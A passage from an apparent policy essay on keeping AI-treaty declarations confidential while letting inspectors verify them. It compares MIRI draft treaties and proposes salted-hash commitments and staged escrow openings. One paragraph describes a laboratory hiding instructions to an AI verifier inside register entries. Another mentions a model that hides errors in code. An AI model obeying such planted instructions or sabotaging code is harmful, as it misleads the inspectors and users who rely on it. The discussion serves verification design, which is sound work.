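Each of these schemes eventually requires someone to read sensitive entries. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 inspectorate staff can read the whole register and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 40%. If only three people can read it, the chance is about 3%.

MIRI has published two drafts with different confidentiality rules. The table compares the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It with the later draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

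| Question | Draft treaty | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns about declared training runs? | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation, when it informs all parties | The agency, the United States and China |
| Who supervises the runs? | The agency's staff | The agency's staff, with American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| May inspectors take data away? | Safeguards against copying and disclosure | The same safeguards, and inspectors may not remove data or storage devices |
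| Who receives reports from interviews with researchers? | A council of 15 states | A council that starts with only the United States and China |

Under both drafts, the agency should keep as much of the interview material confidential as it can. The draft treaty also instructs inspectors on challenge inspections to pass on only what is relevant to compliance. It makes revealing a whistleblower's identity a violation, but its clause on commercial and state secrets only requires the agency to take precautions.

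Scher and colleagues' draft is probably more realistic about trust, since neither the United States nor China is likely to accept an agency's word that the other is complying. But if it were applied to research models, it would give Laboratory A's list to the government the laboratory most wants to hide it from. The draft treaty, by contrast, protects the list better but would require rivals to trust the agency much more.

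Commitments offer a compromise. Laboratory A could send salted hashes of its entries to both governments, and send the entries and salts only to the inspectorate. If the inspectorate reported a violation, it would reveal the relevant entries and salts, and the rival government could check them against the hashes it already had. The hashes wouldn't match if the laboratory had changed an entry afterwards or the inspectorate had invented one.

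Scher and colleagues also suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence agencies, which don't pass on shared information without the supplying agency's consent. A declaration scheme would need an exception for violations, since no laboratory would agree to release evidence against itself. Their draft also lets sensitive facilities have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, though they concede that other parties might think this unfair.

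Software could reduce the number of people who need to read the register. Scher and Thiergart suggest using AI systems to process sensitive data and output only a harmless result, which they think might take one to four years to develop. Such a system could compare a laboratory's entries and report only that entry 212 contradicts entry 87. But the laboratory could hide instructions to the AI in the text of a purpose entry. Scher and Thiergart say these systems would have to resist such manipulation better than current ones do, and that a model capable enough for the work might not be trustworthy.

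### Who gains from the delay?

A sealed entry could be false, and nobody can tell until someone opens it. Random openings discourage lying, but each one reveals a secret. If a rival opened 59 of a laboratory's 1,200 entries every year, chosen at random from the whole list, it would have seen about 40% of them after ten years. Letting only the inspectorate open entries avoids most of this exposure.

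The escrow's delay protects North Korea if the talks fail before it has opened every entry. But a state with a false list could use the same delay to collect the benefits of an agreement for two years, then leave before it had to open the false entries.

The order in which entries are opened therefore matters. Philippe and colleagues note that random selection would give the United States more confidence, while North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that are already known or less sensitive. For research models, the inspectorate should see the most dangerous entries first, because a cheat would gain the most from delaying those.

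### Hidden from rivals but not from the government

The escrow and the passports protect one state's secrets from another. In Perry and Zhukov's scheme, each country calculates all its salts from one secret key. This makes sense for warheads, which the government already owns. If an AI treaty used the same scheme, a laboratory's own government could open every entry, and so could anyone who stole the key and had copies of the records.

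The government might also want to use the declared models. A cyber-attack unit, for example, could use a model that hides errors in code, and the declaration would show where to get it. Scher and colleagues cite the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which already lets the government forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions, as a precedent for restricting AI research. A laboratory might see the Act as a good reason to declare as little as possible.

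Each laboratory could instead have its own key and send its entries directly to the inspectorate, so that its government would receive only salted hashes. Governments would probably object, because the treaty would make them responsible for declarations they couldn't read. They could also order a laboratory to tell them what it had declared, which encryption can't prevent.

The remaining protection is legal. A treaty could forbid governments from using declarations for anything except checking compliance, and auditors inside the laboratories could watch for models being removed for other purposes. Rival states would have a strong interest in enforcing this rule because they would be the most likely targets of misuse.
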